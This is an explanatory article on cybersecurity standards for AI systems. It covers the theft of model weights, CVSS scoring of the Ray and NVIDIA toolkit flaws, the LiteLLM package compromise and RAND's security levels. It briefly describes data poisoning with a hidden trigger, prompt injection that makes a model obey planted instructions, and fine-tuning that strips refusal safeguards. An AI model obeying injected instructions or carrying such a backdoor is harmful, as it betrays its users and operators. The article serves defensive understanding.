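# Cybersecurity standards for AI systems, from finding high-risk vulnerabilities to developing sensitive models securely

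## What is being protected, from whom, and what a security standard is

Cybersecurity standards for AI systems set out how developers and operators should guard those systems against theft, sabotage and tampering. Most of the safeguards come from ordinary computer security, the kind used at banks and power companies, but they protect something newer, a model's weights. To train a model, a developer feeds it large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. The weights are the finished numbers, and a large model has billions of them. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone who can read those files can copy them.

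Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words). Those figures are early, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Rebuilding such a model would also take chips, data and know-how. A thief with the weights needs only hardware to run them on and the architecture, the fixed structure that the weights fit into, and RAND's researchers thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

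A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor requests, filter answers and close the accounts of people who abuse it, but it can't do any of this when someone else runs a stolen copy. The copy does keep its training to refuse certain requests, but this is a weak safeguard. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, researchers have shown that further training on relatively few examples can remove such safeguards and leave the model's abilities intact. The developer also can't recall a copy once it circulates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this point about weights that developers publish on purpose, and it also applies to stolen weights once the thief passes them on.

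RAND left published, or "open-weight", models out of its study because guarding one copy of a public file does not stop anyone from getting another. People who download such a model still need to know that nobody altered the file before it reached them.

As of December 2025, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND had earlier counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both statements can be true because a model can leak without a break-in. The lack of confirmed thefts is also limited evidence that none has occurred, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

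Possible thieves range from amateur hackers to the intelligence services of leading states, so RAND sorted attackers into five classes and matched a level of protection to each. States have the strongest reasons to try, because a government that obtained a rival country's best model could erase a technological lead that may be years long. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who generally agreed that insiders are also a significant source of risk. Insiders are people with legitimate access who act willingly, under pressure or because they have been deceived. The experts agreed much less about what the most capable states can do.

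### The assets

Weights are the most concentrated prize, but a developer has other things to lose, and some of them are harder to guard.

- Model weights reach terabytes in size for the largest models, and this helps the defender, since a transfer of that size is easier to notice and to block. Most people who use a model inside a company never need to read the raw numbers, so the company can offer them an interface that answers questions without giving out the file.
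- Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, the architecture among them. They take up very little space. An engineer can carry an architecture out in his head, and many more employees need to know it than need to read the weights.
- Training data often comes from the public web or from commercial suppliers, so the developer seldom has exclusive control of it. Tampering can matter here as much as theft.
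- Source code covers the programs that train, test and run the model. An attacker who can change the code, or one of the outside software libraries on which it relies, may be able to change what the model learns without touching the data.
- The data centre holds the chips and networks on which the model trains and runs. RAND's list of physical routes to the weights includes direct access to the machines and portable devices that someone plants on the premises, and it goes as far as an armed break-in or a military takeover.

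Commercial developers cannot take the weights of a model they sell off the network, which would be the obvious way to protect a valuable file, because customers expect to reach the model online at any hour. The weights must therefore be in the memory of machines that answer requests from strangers. Much of the difficulty in AI security standards comes from this constraint.

Security engineers classify harms to such assets by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and a thief who copies the weights breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has altered a system or diverted it from its purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an image classifier that an attacker has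 corrupted during training. The classifier works normally unless a picture contains a small square of white pixels, in which case it returns the label the attacker chose. Availability means that legitimate users can get the service when they need it. An attacker can reduce availability with inputs that make a model use far more computation and energy than usual, which slows the service for everyone else.

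Terminology varies slightly between communities. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where most security engineers write "confidentiality". For generative models, which produce text or images, they add misuse as a separate goal, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's use. *Super Intelligence Security Center*, from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes its subject more briefly as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

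### Attacks on the model and ordinary intrusion

Some attacks exploit the way machine learning works and have no close counterpart in older software.

- In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters part of the material on which a model trains, so that the model learns something the attacker wants it to learn.
- In evasion, the attacker changes an input to a finished model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads it, as when a vision system takes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.
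- In model extraction, the attacker tries to recover details of a model's architecture or weights, typically by sending it queries and studying the answers.
- In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that an application will join to its own trusted instructions, such as a web page that an AI assistant reads, so that the model may obey the planted ones.

These attacks predate chatbots. Researchers described poisoning attacks on systems that detect computer worms in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. The attacks also require different levels of access. To poison a model, an attacker needs some control over its training data, and controlling a few public web pages that the developer later collects may be enough. Some forms of extraction and evasion require only the access that any customer has.

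Defences against these attacks have less theoretical support than encryption does. Cryptographers can prove some schemes secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers adopt most countermeasures because they seem to work in practice. A new attack can therefore defeat a measure that passed every earlier test. This is a problem for standards, because an auditor can confirm that a developer has installed a filter against prompt injection but learn little about how well it will work next year.

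Of the four attacks, only extraction aims directly at the weights. RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to steal a model's weights, and classed only five as specific to AI. Two of the five, extraction and distillation, work through the model's answers. Distillation means training a second model on the outputs of the first. The other three are break-ins through AI software, using flaws in machine-learning programs, components that a supplier has sabotaged, or a prompt that makes the system run the attacker's code.

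The remaining 33 vectors could be used against any organisation that keeps secrets on computers. An attacker can exploit a program that nobody has updated, trick an employee into giving up a password, find a forgotten copy of the file on a less secure server, or pay someone on the staff. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on how feasible the digital break-ins are, but most agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about the AI-specific vectors. The count suggests that a developer that hardens its model but is careless with passwords has left its weights exposed, though it does not measure how often attackers will use each vector.

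RAND's study and NIST's taxonomy cover different kinds of attack. The taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, leaves attacks on the underlying computers to the older literature. RAND's study excludes data poisoning, and also prompt injection unless it leads to code execution, because neither is likely to be part of a theft. A developer needs protection against both kinds of attack, and each can make the other easier. For example, someone who has stolen the weights can study the model's inner workings to design stronger evasion attacks, which may then succeed against the original still in service.

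### Guidance, catalogues, standards and laws

People use "standard" loosely for several kinds of document, which differ in whom they bind and who checks compliance. To see the differences, suppose a developer wants only a few named engineers to be able to read its model's weights.

Voluntary guidance would recommend the restriction and explain why, but the developer could ignore it. NIST states in a footnote to *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the guidance has no force of law and creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence.

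A control catalogue is a general list of specified safeguards, called controls, from which organisations choose. It would include the restriction as one item among many. The best-known American example is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which was written for information systems of all kinds, so its access controls are not specific to model weights.

An overlay fills that gap. It selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system, so it could state how the general rule on access applies to a file of weights. NIST is drafting a series of overlays for AI in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (COSAiS), and like the taxonomy, they are guidelines.

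A technical standard turns the restriction into a requirement precise enough to test. It might specify how the developer must grant access, how often the developer must review the list of names and what records it must keep. Committees of experts usually write such standards, often under an international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A technical standard is not binding on its own, but a customer can write it into a contract or a legislature can write it into law.

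In certification, an outside assessor examines a developer and attests that it met a named standard. Accredited firms certify organizations against ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security. A certificate covers only what the assessor examined at the time, so a company could hold a valid one for its office systems but not for the computers that train its models. Readers can tell which systems a certificate covers by checking its scope.

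A legal duty requires the developer to protect the weights, and a regulator or a court can penalise it for failing. Legislators often word such duties broadly, requiring "adequate" or "appropriate" security, and leave the detail to technical standards. A voluntary document can therefore require far more than a binding statute, which may be so general that two companies with very different defences both claim to comply.

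### New names for US bodies

The phrase "Super Intelligence" in the titles of NIST's overlays and the NSA's centre comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Its full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not require them to alter documents already issued, and it does not change the wording of statutes.

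The order defines "superintelligence" (SI) as the technologies that the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence covers, so a rule for "SI systems" applies to an ordinary image classifier as well as to the most capable model. Researchers have long used the term more narrowly, for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. The definition may change, since the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new one for Congress.

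Several bodies and projects appear in the literature under more than one name. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly the AI Security Center, works on the security of AI in US national security systems and among defence contractors. NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts. After the order, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its role is to help industry write voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for abilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The overlay project, formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), took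 its present name on 20 October 2026, and NIST's earlier drafts still carry the old one.

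## Finding dangerous faults in the software and hardware AI runs on

Running an AI model requires software that loads its weights onto chips, divides the work among machines and handles requests and responses. Thousands of organisations use the same software for these jobs, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. Such flaws predate modern AI, and security teams have an established procedure for reporting, numbering and scoring them. Many teams use the scores to decide what to fix first.

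### How a flaw gets its number

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. Outside researchers find many of them and customarily report them privately to the maker first, so that a fix is ready by the time the public, including attackers, learns of the problem.

A flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects AI programs to NVIDIA's chips, followed this route in 2025. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported it on 17 May through the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, according to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*. The contest's organiser, Zero Day Initiative, lists the report to NVIDIA under a later date, 5 June, in its *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 15 July and numbered the flaw CVE-2025-23266, and Wiz published its own account two days later.

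CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public catalogue of known flaws. It gives each flaw a number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that everyone can use the same name for it. Scanners, which check the software on a company's machines against lists of known flaws and report the matches, depend on these names. Some makers, including NVIDIA, number the flaws in their own products. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the catalogue, can also assign numbers, so a flaw can be listed even if its maker objects.

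NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes CVE entries and adds technical details. For many flaws it also gives a severity score, which is not part of the CVE number.

### How the score works

The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns the system. FIRST has released version 4.0, but NVD has not used it to score either of the infrastructure flaws discussed below, so this section uses version 3.1, from 2019.

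FIRST divides the metrics into three groups. Base metrics describe the features of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. Temporal metrics describe what changes over time, such as whether attack code is in circulation. Environmental metrics describe one organisation's systems. Analysts usually publish only the base score. To produce it, they assume that the attacker already knows the target well, and they score the worst outcome that is reasonably likely.

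Analysts choose a value for each of eight base metrics. Seven of the values have numerical weights, and the eighth, scope, determines which version of the formula applies. The table gives the values for a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet without a login or help from a user, and that does the greatest harm to all three security properties.

| Metric | Question for the analyst | Value | Weight |
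|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From how far away can the attacker act? | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Must some other person do something first? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Does the harm cross into a separately protected system? | Unchanged | none |
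| Confidentiality | How much can the attacker read? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | How far can the attacker shut the service down? | High | 0.56 |

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation. The first step combines the three kinds of harm:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915

Multiplying the unrounded result by 6.42 gives an impact of 5.87. The second step measures how easy the attack is:

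8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The two results add up to 9.76. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the base score is 9.8. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical.

The first step multiplies together the fractions that each kind of harm leaves intact, so the first high impact contributes 3.60 points, while the second and third together add only 2.27. A flaw that lets a stranger read everything but change nothing therefore scores 7.5 instead of 9.8. This matters to AI developers because the theft of model weights is that kind of harm.

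Some standards base rules on the score. Merchants that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more, according to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019). A rule like this is easy to audit, but its value depends on the quality of the score and the list of flaws behind it.

### Ray and the disputed flaw

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work over a group of machines, called a cluster. Large models need this because they do not fit into one machine's memory. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, has named Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the framework's users.

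In November 2023 security researchers published five flaws in Ray, and Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that the interface for submitting jobs required no login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run any code they chose on the cluster. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022*, an entry in Google's database of flaws in open-source software, gives the flaw a base score of 9.8, with the same value on every metric as in the worked example.

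Anyscale did not accept that this was a vulnerability. The company argued in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so operators must keep strangers away from the whole cluster. It had considered adding a login but held back for fear that users would rely on it and neglect the security of the surrounding network. It conceded that a login could be useful as a second layer of defence, and promised to add one. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), customers with version 2.52.0 or later can turn on token authentication, which requires the user's software to present a secret code. NVD still marks the flaw as disputed.

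The CVE Program marks an entry as disputed without deciding which side is right. Oligo Security, which sells security software, found that many scanners ignored disputed entries and that Google's database did not at first include this one. A team could therefore scan its machines, get a clean result and still have a cluster open to the internet.

Attackers used the gap. Oligo reported in 2024 that it had found hundreds of compromised clusters, with the earliest evidence dating from 5 September 2023, more than two months before the flaw became public. Many of the intruders were mining cryptocurrency on the clusters' chips, but their access also exposed database passwords, models in training, and credentials for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. With those credentials, an intruder could have replaced a company's published models with altered ones. Anyscale told TechTarget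 that it had received no reports of exploitation. Oligo has a commercial interest in alarming figures, but it published technical traces that other investigators could check. CVEFeed's *CVE-2023-48022* lists a news report from November 2025 in which Oligo warned of new attacks through the same flaw, two years after its disclosure.

The scoring rules partly support Anyscale's position. FIRST tells analysts to assume that a product is set up in the vulnerable way unless that set-up is unreasonable, which includes any set-up the maker's documentation rules out. Anyscale's documentation did tell users to keep Ray inside a controlled network. However, Oligo found that Ray's official deployment guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, encouraged users to make the control page reachable on every network connection the machine had. Users who followed that guide could expose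 their clusters without ignoring any advice they had read. Operators need to know that their clusters are exposed whether or not the problem counts as a "vulnerability", and the dispute made it less likely that they would.

### The NVIDIA flaw and shared clouds

Nobody disputed CVE-2025-23266, which mattered because of how cloud companies share machines among customers. A container is a packaged program that runs separately from its neighbours but uses the same underlying operating system. Containers let a cloud company put several customers on one expensive machine full of AI chips, as long as no customer can get out of their own container.

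NVIDIA's toolkit prepares each container to use the chips, and part of this work runs with high privileges on the host, the machine that runs the containers. The flaw let an attacker take control of the host through a malicious container. If only one company uses the machine, the attacker must first get such a container onto it, perhaps by deceiving an employee or tampering with a supplier's package. But many shared AI clouds let customers run their own containers, so an attacker needs only an ordinary customer account to begin. Wiz explained that an attacker who controlled the host could steal or alter the data and private models of every other customer on the same hardware.

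Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025). That figure measures how widely people had installed the toolkit, not how many of those environments let strangers share a machine, which is where Wiz thought the danger was greatest.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team, gives the flaw a base score of 9.0. The flaw is harder to exploit than the Ray flaw because the attacker needs some prior access and a position on a neighbouring network, so its exploitability score is only 2.3. It is still rated critical because the harm can cross from one protected system into another, which the scoring system counts as a change of scope. Without that change, the same values would give 8.0.

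Small judgements can also change a flaw's severity rating. The Zero Day Initiative describes this one as open to "local" attackers, who can already run code on the machine. If an analyst entered "local" instead of "adjacent network", the score would fall to 8.8, below the critical range.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Wiz advised security teams to start with hosts that run containers from untrusted or public sources, rather than the internet-facing machines that many teams fix first, because a host can receive a malicious container without being connected to the internet. Wiz had found a similar escape in the same software the year before, and concluded that operators should not rely on containers alone to keep customers apart. It recommended at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, which gives each customer a separate operating system.

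### A poisoned package

Ray and NVIDIA's toolkit had faults that their makers left in by design or by mistake. In March 2026, attackers instead added a fault to LiteLLM, a popular Python package that gives developers a single way to reach hundreds of language models. Such programs often hold the passwords and access keys for all the services they connect to.

On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public site from which Python developers download packages. The security vendor Trend Micro found that they stole cloud credentials and the keys engineers use to log in to servers. According to an advisory circulated on Openwall's open-source security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), the attackers had obtained the credential for publishing new versions. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) attributes the attack to a group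 called TeamPCP.

In their *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM's maintainers write that they believe the token leaked through Trivy, a scanner they ran on their own code to find security faults. Someone had already compromised the scanner.

Accounts differ on how long the compromised versions were available. LiteLLM's maintainers put it at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert to British health services, gives 13:38 as the time PyPI quarantined them, about three hours after they appeared. By either account, they were gone before the advisory that Openwall circulated, which is timed 16:15. A scanner that relied on the advisory could therefore have told a team that it had installed the package, but could not have prevented the installation. According to Trend Micro, the attack was discovered because the attackers had made a programming error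 that crashed their victims' machines. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

People who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image "pins" the exact version of each component and does not fetch new ones automatically. But a team that never updates its pinned versions also misses fixes, so it is safer to pin versions and update them only after checking the new ones.

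Eleven days before the attack, the NSA had listed *AI ML Supply Chain Risks and Mitigations* among its guidance, a joint document that NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) had presented a week earlier. A supply chain here means everything that a developer obtains from someone else or has to manage in order to deliver an AI system. As TechInformed reports, the document names six components:

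- training data
- models
- software
- infrastructure
- hardware
- third-party services

Each of them can introduce vulnerabilities, and Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* mentions risks to confidentiality among the results. It also recommends that buyers turn these risks into questions and requirements for suppliers. After the LiteLLM incident, a buyer might ask who holds the credentials to publish updates and whether the supplier's security tools can read them. The advice is voluntary and depends on suppliers knowing the answers. LiteLLM's maintainers, for example, could have accurately described their scanning with Trivy without knowing that it was unsafe.

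### What the base score leaves out

A base score is the same for every owner. The flaw in Ray scores 9.8 whether students use the cluster to train small models for practice or a frontier developer keeps its newest weights there. FIRST puts money lost in a breach and threats to life or property outside the scope of CVSS. In its user guide, it warns that a score measures the severity of a flaw and should not be used alone to assess risk. The rest of the assessment is harder than obtaining the score, so a busy team may stop at the score.

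The score can also be too low for flaws that expose model weights. Suppose a flaw let any stranger download a developer's weights without altering a file or slowing the service. Its base score would be 7.5, the same score FIRST's user guide gives a flaw that reveals a web server's administrator password. A team that fixed critical flaws first would get to this one only after flaws that might only let an attacker take over a public web page.

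Scoring flaws separately can also understate the danger when an attacker combines them. FIRST's guide describes two such flaws. One gives a remote attacker limited access if a user can be induced to help, and the formula scores it 6.3. The other gives full control, but only to someone already on the machine, and scores 7.8. An attacker who uses the first to reach the second gets full control remotely, and the combination scores 8.8. FIRST allows analysts to publish a combined score, though it says that chaining is "not a formal metric". Someone must first notice that the flaws can be combined, and they may be in products from different makers whose analysts never share their findings. In the LiteLLM case, the chain ran from a compromised scanner to a leaked token, then to a poisoned package, and then to the credentials of the people who installed it.

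Weaknesses in people and buildings mostly have no score. FIRST defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software or hardware, so an engineer who takes bribes or a data centre whose guards do not check badges would not get a CVE number. In a related case, the LiteLLM advisory lists an alias from a separate series of identifiers for malicious packages, because the code had no accidental flaw to catalogue and worked more or less as the attackers intended.

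CVSS scores a flaw much lower if an attacker must physically touch the machine to exploit it. With that requirement, the flaw in the worked example would fall from 9.8 to 6.8. FIRST's reason is that far fewer people can reach a machine in person than over a network. This is sensible for an ordinary company, which anyone on the internet might attack, but a developer with a valuable model has to worry about a few very capable opponents. An intelligence service may find it easier to place someone in a data centre than to defeat well-maintained software. RAND's security levels rank attack routes by the kind of attacker who could use them.

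### How far an operator can correct the score

CVSS already has a partial remedy for this. Its environmental metrics let an operator rate how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter on a given system, each as low, medium or high. A high rating for confidentiality multiplies the weight given to a loss of confidentiality by 1.5. For the flaw that only leaks files, this raises the impact from 3.60 to 5.39 and the score from 7.5 to 9.3. If a developer rated the servers holding its model weights this way, the flaw would move into the critical band, where it belongs. This is an improvement that takes little effort.

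The confidentiality requirement changes scores less at the top of the scale. The formula caps the combined harm at 0.915, and a flaw with three high impacts has practically reached that cap. The Ray flaw, for example, scores 9.8 whether the requirement is set to medium or high. A developer with several critical flaws to repair therefore cannot use this setting to find the one that endangers its weights.

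The settings are also coarse. "High" is the correct choice for a server that holds customers' names and bank details, and no higher setting exists for a model that a rival state wants. FIRST's guide allows an operator to lower the requirement to medium if the data is encrypted in storage. This would usually be a mistake for model weights, because disk encryption does not protect the readable copy in memory while a machine answers requests.

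Operators can also correct the score downwards. If Ray runs on a secure network that the internet cannot reach, as Anyscale asked, an operator may change the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent", which lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.8. The flaw is still serious. A fair summary of the dispute seems to be that a secure network reduces the danger, but anyone who gets inside it can still take over the cluster.

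NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that the database supplies base metrics but users must set the environmental ones, since only they know their own systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding environmental information and information about current threats. An operator has to know which machines hold the weights before it can mark them, so a server with a forgotten copy will keep its earlier rating. Environmental metrics also can't account for a bribed engineer, because bribery has no CVSS score to adjust.

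### AI and the time left for repairs

A score is useful only if defenders have time to act on it, and automation reduces that time. In September 2026 the NSA issued guidance on adversaries who use AI to automate intrusion (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats*). The immediate steps it recommended were conventional: listing what is on the network, requiring multifactor authentication, and installing patches.

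Automated intrusion mainly threatens organisations that are slow to install repairs. Automated discovery, in which an AI system searches code for unreported flaws, would also increase the risk before a repair is available. For about two months between Wiz's report of the NVIDIA flaw and the bulletin, operators had no CVE number to look up and no repair to install, and they were safe only if nobody else found the flaw. As more people get tools that can find such flaws, someone else is more likely to do so. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, but makers must still repair each one and operators must install the repair. If flaws are found faster than people can deal with them, more will have to wait, and the order of repair will matter more. The government review of AI flaws that US legislators have proposed would also have to rank flaws, and sorting them by base score would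 be a poor way to start.

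## RAND's five security levels for model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, bases its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, on five classes of attacker, one for each level. A CVSS score, by contrast, rates a flaw regardless of who might exploit it.

The scale is still in use. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since extended it to techniques and know-how. Sella Nevo, the first-named author of the 2024 report, used it in 2025 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to place Google DeepMind's plans for some of its riskiest models at SL2.

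### How RAND made the scale

Five of the six authors worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, at the security company Pattern Labs. Donations to RAND paid for the study. Josh Wallin of the think tank Center for a New American Security and Michael Vermeer of RAND reviewed it before publication.

RAND drew on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts, and another four had previously worked at such companies. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, and two studied insider threats. These experts gave RAND access to knowledge that companies and intelligence agencies seldom publish. Many of them also worked for companies that would have to meet the levels they helped set.

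RAND first defined the classes of attacker and listed the routes someone might use to reach the weights. It then asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed by each route, showed them the draft estimates, and held workshops where they could debate those estimates. Finally, it assigned safeguards to the five security levels.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the largest operation it covers.

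| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
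| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The budget is for a single operation and excludes what the attacker already owns, which matters most for states. A state that has already paid $500,000 for a secret flaw in a web browser, for example, can use it many times at little further cost, so the price is a poor guide to whether the state would use it on any one target.

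RAND estimated that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer deciding whether it needs the highest level of protection therefore has to judge whether a state would consider its model important enough to target with one of those few OC5 operations.

Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3. A senior researcher has much less money and hacking skill than a gang of ten, but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same. The safeguards against each overlap only partly, so SL3 includes both sets.

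### The 38 routes to the weights

RAND sorted its 38 attack vectors into nine categories. The table gives one vector from each category, with a case RAND cites as a precedent. Most of the cases involve secrets other than AI models, because few thefts of models are known.

| Category | Vectors | Example | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software nobody has updated | Hackers entered LastPass, a password manager, through a flaw in an employee's home computer that the maker had fixed over two years earlier |
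| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff | An attacker breached Uber in 2022 with targeted fraudulent messages |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Obtaining a secret on which a security protocol depends | A 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, which vouched for websites' identities, exposed hundreds of thousands of Iranians' Google accounts |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy | Thieves took a US government employee's laptop with records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel |
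| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction | Researchers recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching computers with no network connection | The security company ESET identified 17 sets of malicious tools that did this through USB devices |
| Physical access | 7 | Entering the premises | Intruders posing as night cleaners put devices that record typing on a London bank's computers |
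| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a service or piece of equipment | Hackers reached the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation system |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or persuading an employee | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The third rule allows for methods that intelligence agencies keep secret, but outsiders cannot check the experts' testimony.

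### Estimating who can do what

For each vector, RAND gave every class of attacker a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only the most common protections, roughly SL1. RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained.

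The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to use the method. Military takeover is clearly possible, since soldiers entered data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup. But RAND gave it only a 2, even for OC5, noting that it would be extremely costly and likely to provoke serious retaliation.

Three vectors show how the estimates work.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
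|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Outdated software is vulnerable even to amateurs. Ready-made toolkits let people with very little expertise look for known flaws, which gives an amateur roughly a 50% chance of succeeding.

The score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3. Only extortion rises as sharply between neighbouring classes. A syndicate can afford to pay people, and an insider with a grievance may need no payment. RAND's researchers add that recruiters can hide whom they work for and adapt their story to the employee. For example, they might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that handing over a file will slow it down.

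In candidate placement, an attacker trains an agent and helps that person get a sensitive job. This is slow and expensive for a criminal gang, but a state can use agents it trained long before choosing the target, since many employers look for similar qualifications.

RAND generally put the safeguards against a vector into the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on it. By that rule, installing software updates promptly belongs in SL1, protection against bribed staff in SL3, and protection against planted staff in SL4. Vectors that weak attackers can use should be dealt with first, since stronger attackers can use them too. Only three vectors score as high as 3 for amateurs: outdated software, deceiving staff, and finding passwords or keys that someone left exposed.

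This order of priority doesn't help a developer that expects a state's best effort (OC5), because it has to defend against nearly all 38 vectors. Thirty-six of them score at least 3 for OC5, and 20 score 5. Nine vectors score 1 for the first three classes and higher only for states, though RAND gives the number as eight in its text. A company that prepares only for criminals may never consider these nine. They include planted employees, armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's power use or sound.

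Unlike CVSS, RAND's security levels cover weaknesses in people and buildings as well as in software, which makes them a better guide in that respect for developers protecting model weights.

The method can also understate the risk from attack vectors with the lowest score. RAND describes vectors with a score of 1 as likely infeasible, although that score covers chances of success up to 20%. If ten independent attackers each had a 20% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. At 5% each, it would be 40%. RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the total risk, but its rule for assigning safeguards uses the score for a single attempt.

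### From SL1 to SL5

Each level has a goal of stopping the matching class of attacker, and a benchmark, a list of safeguards that RAND thought would roughly achieve that goal. Every benchmark includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

SL1 should stop amateurs. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, and the company encrypts the weights, limits who can reach them, and normally installs updates within two weeks. Much of this comes with modern computers and cloud services, so a company could reach SL1 quickly. RAND considered SL1 inadequate against all but the most trivial attackers.

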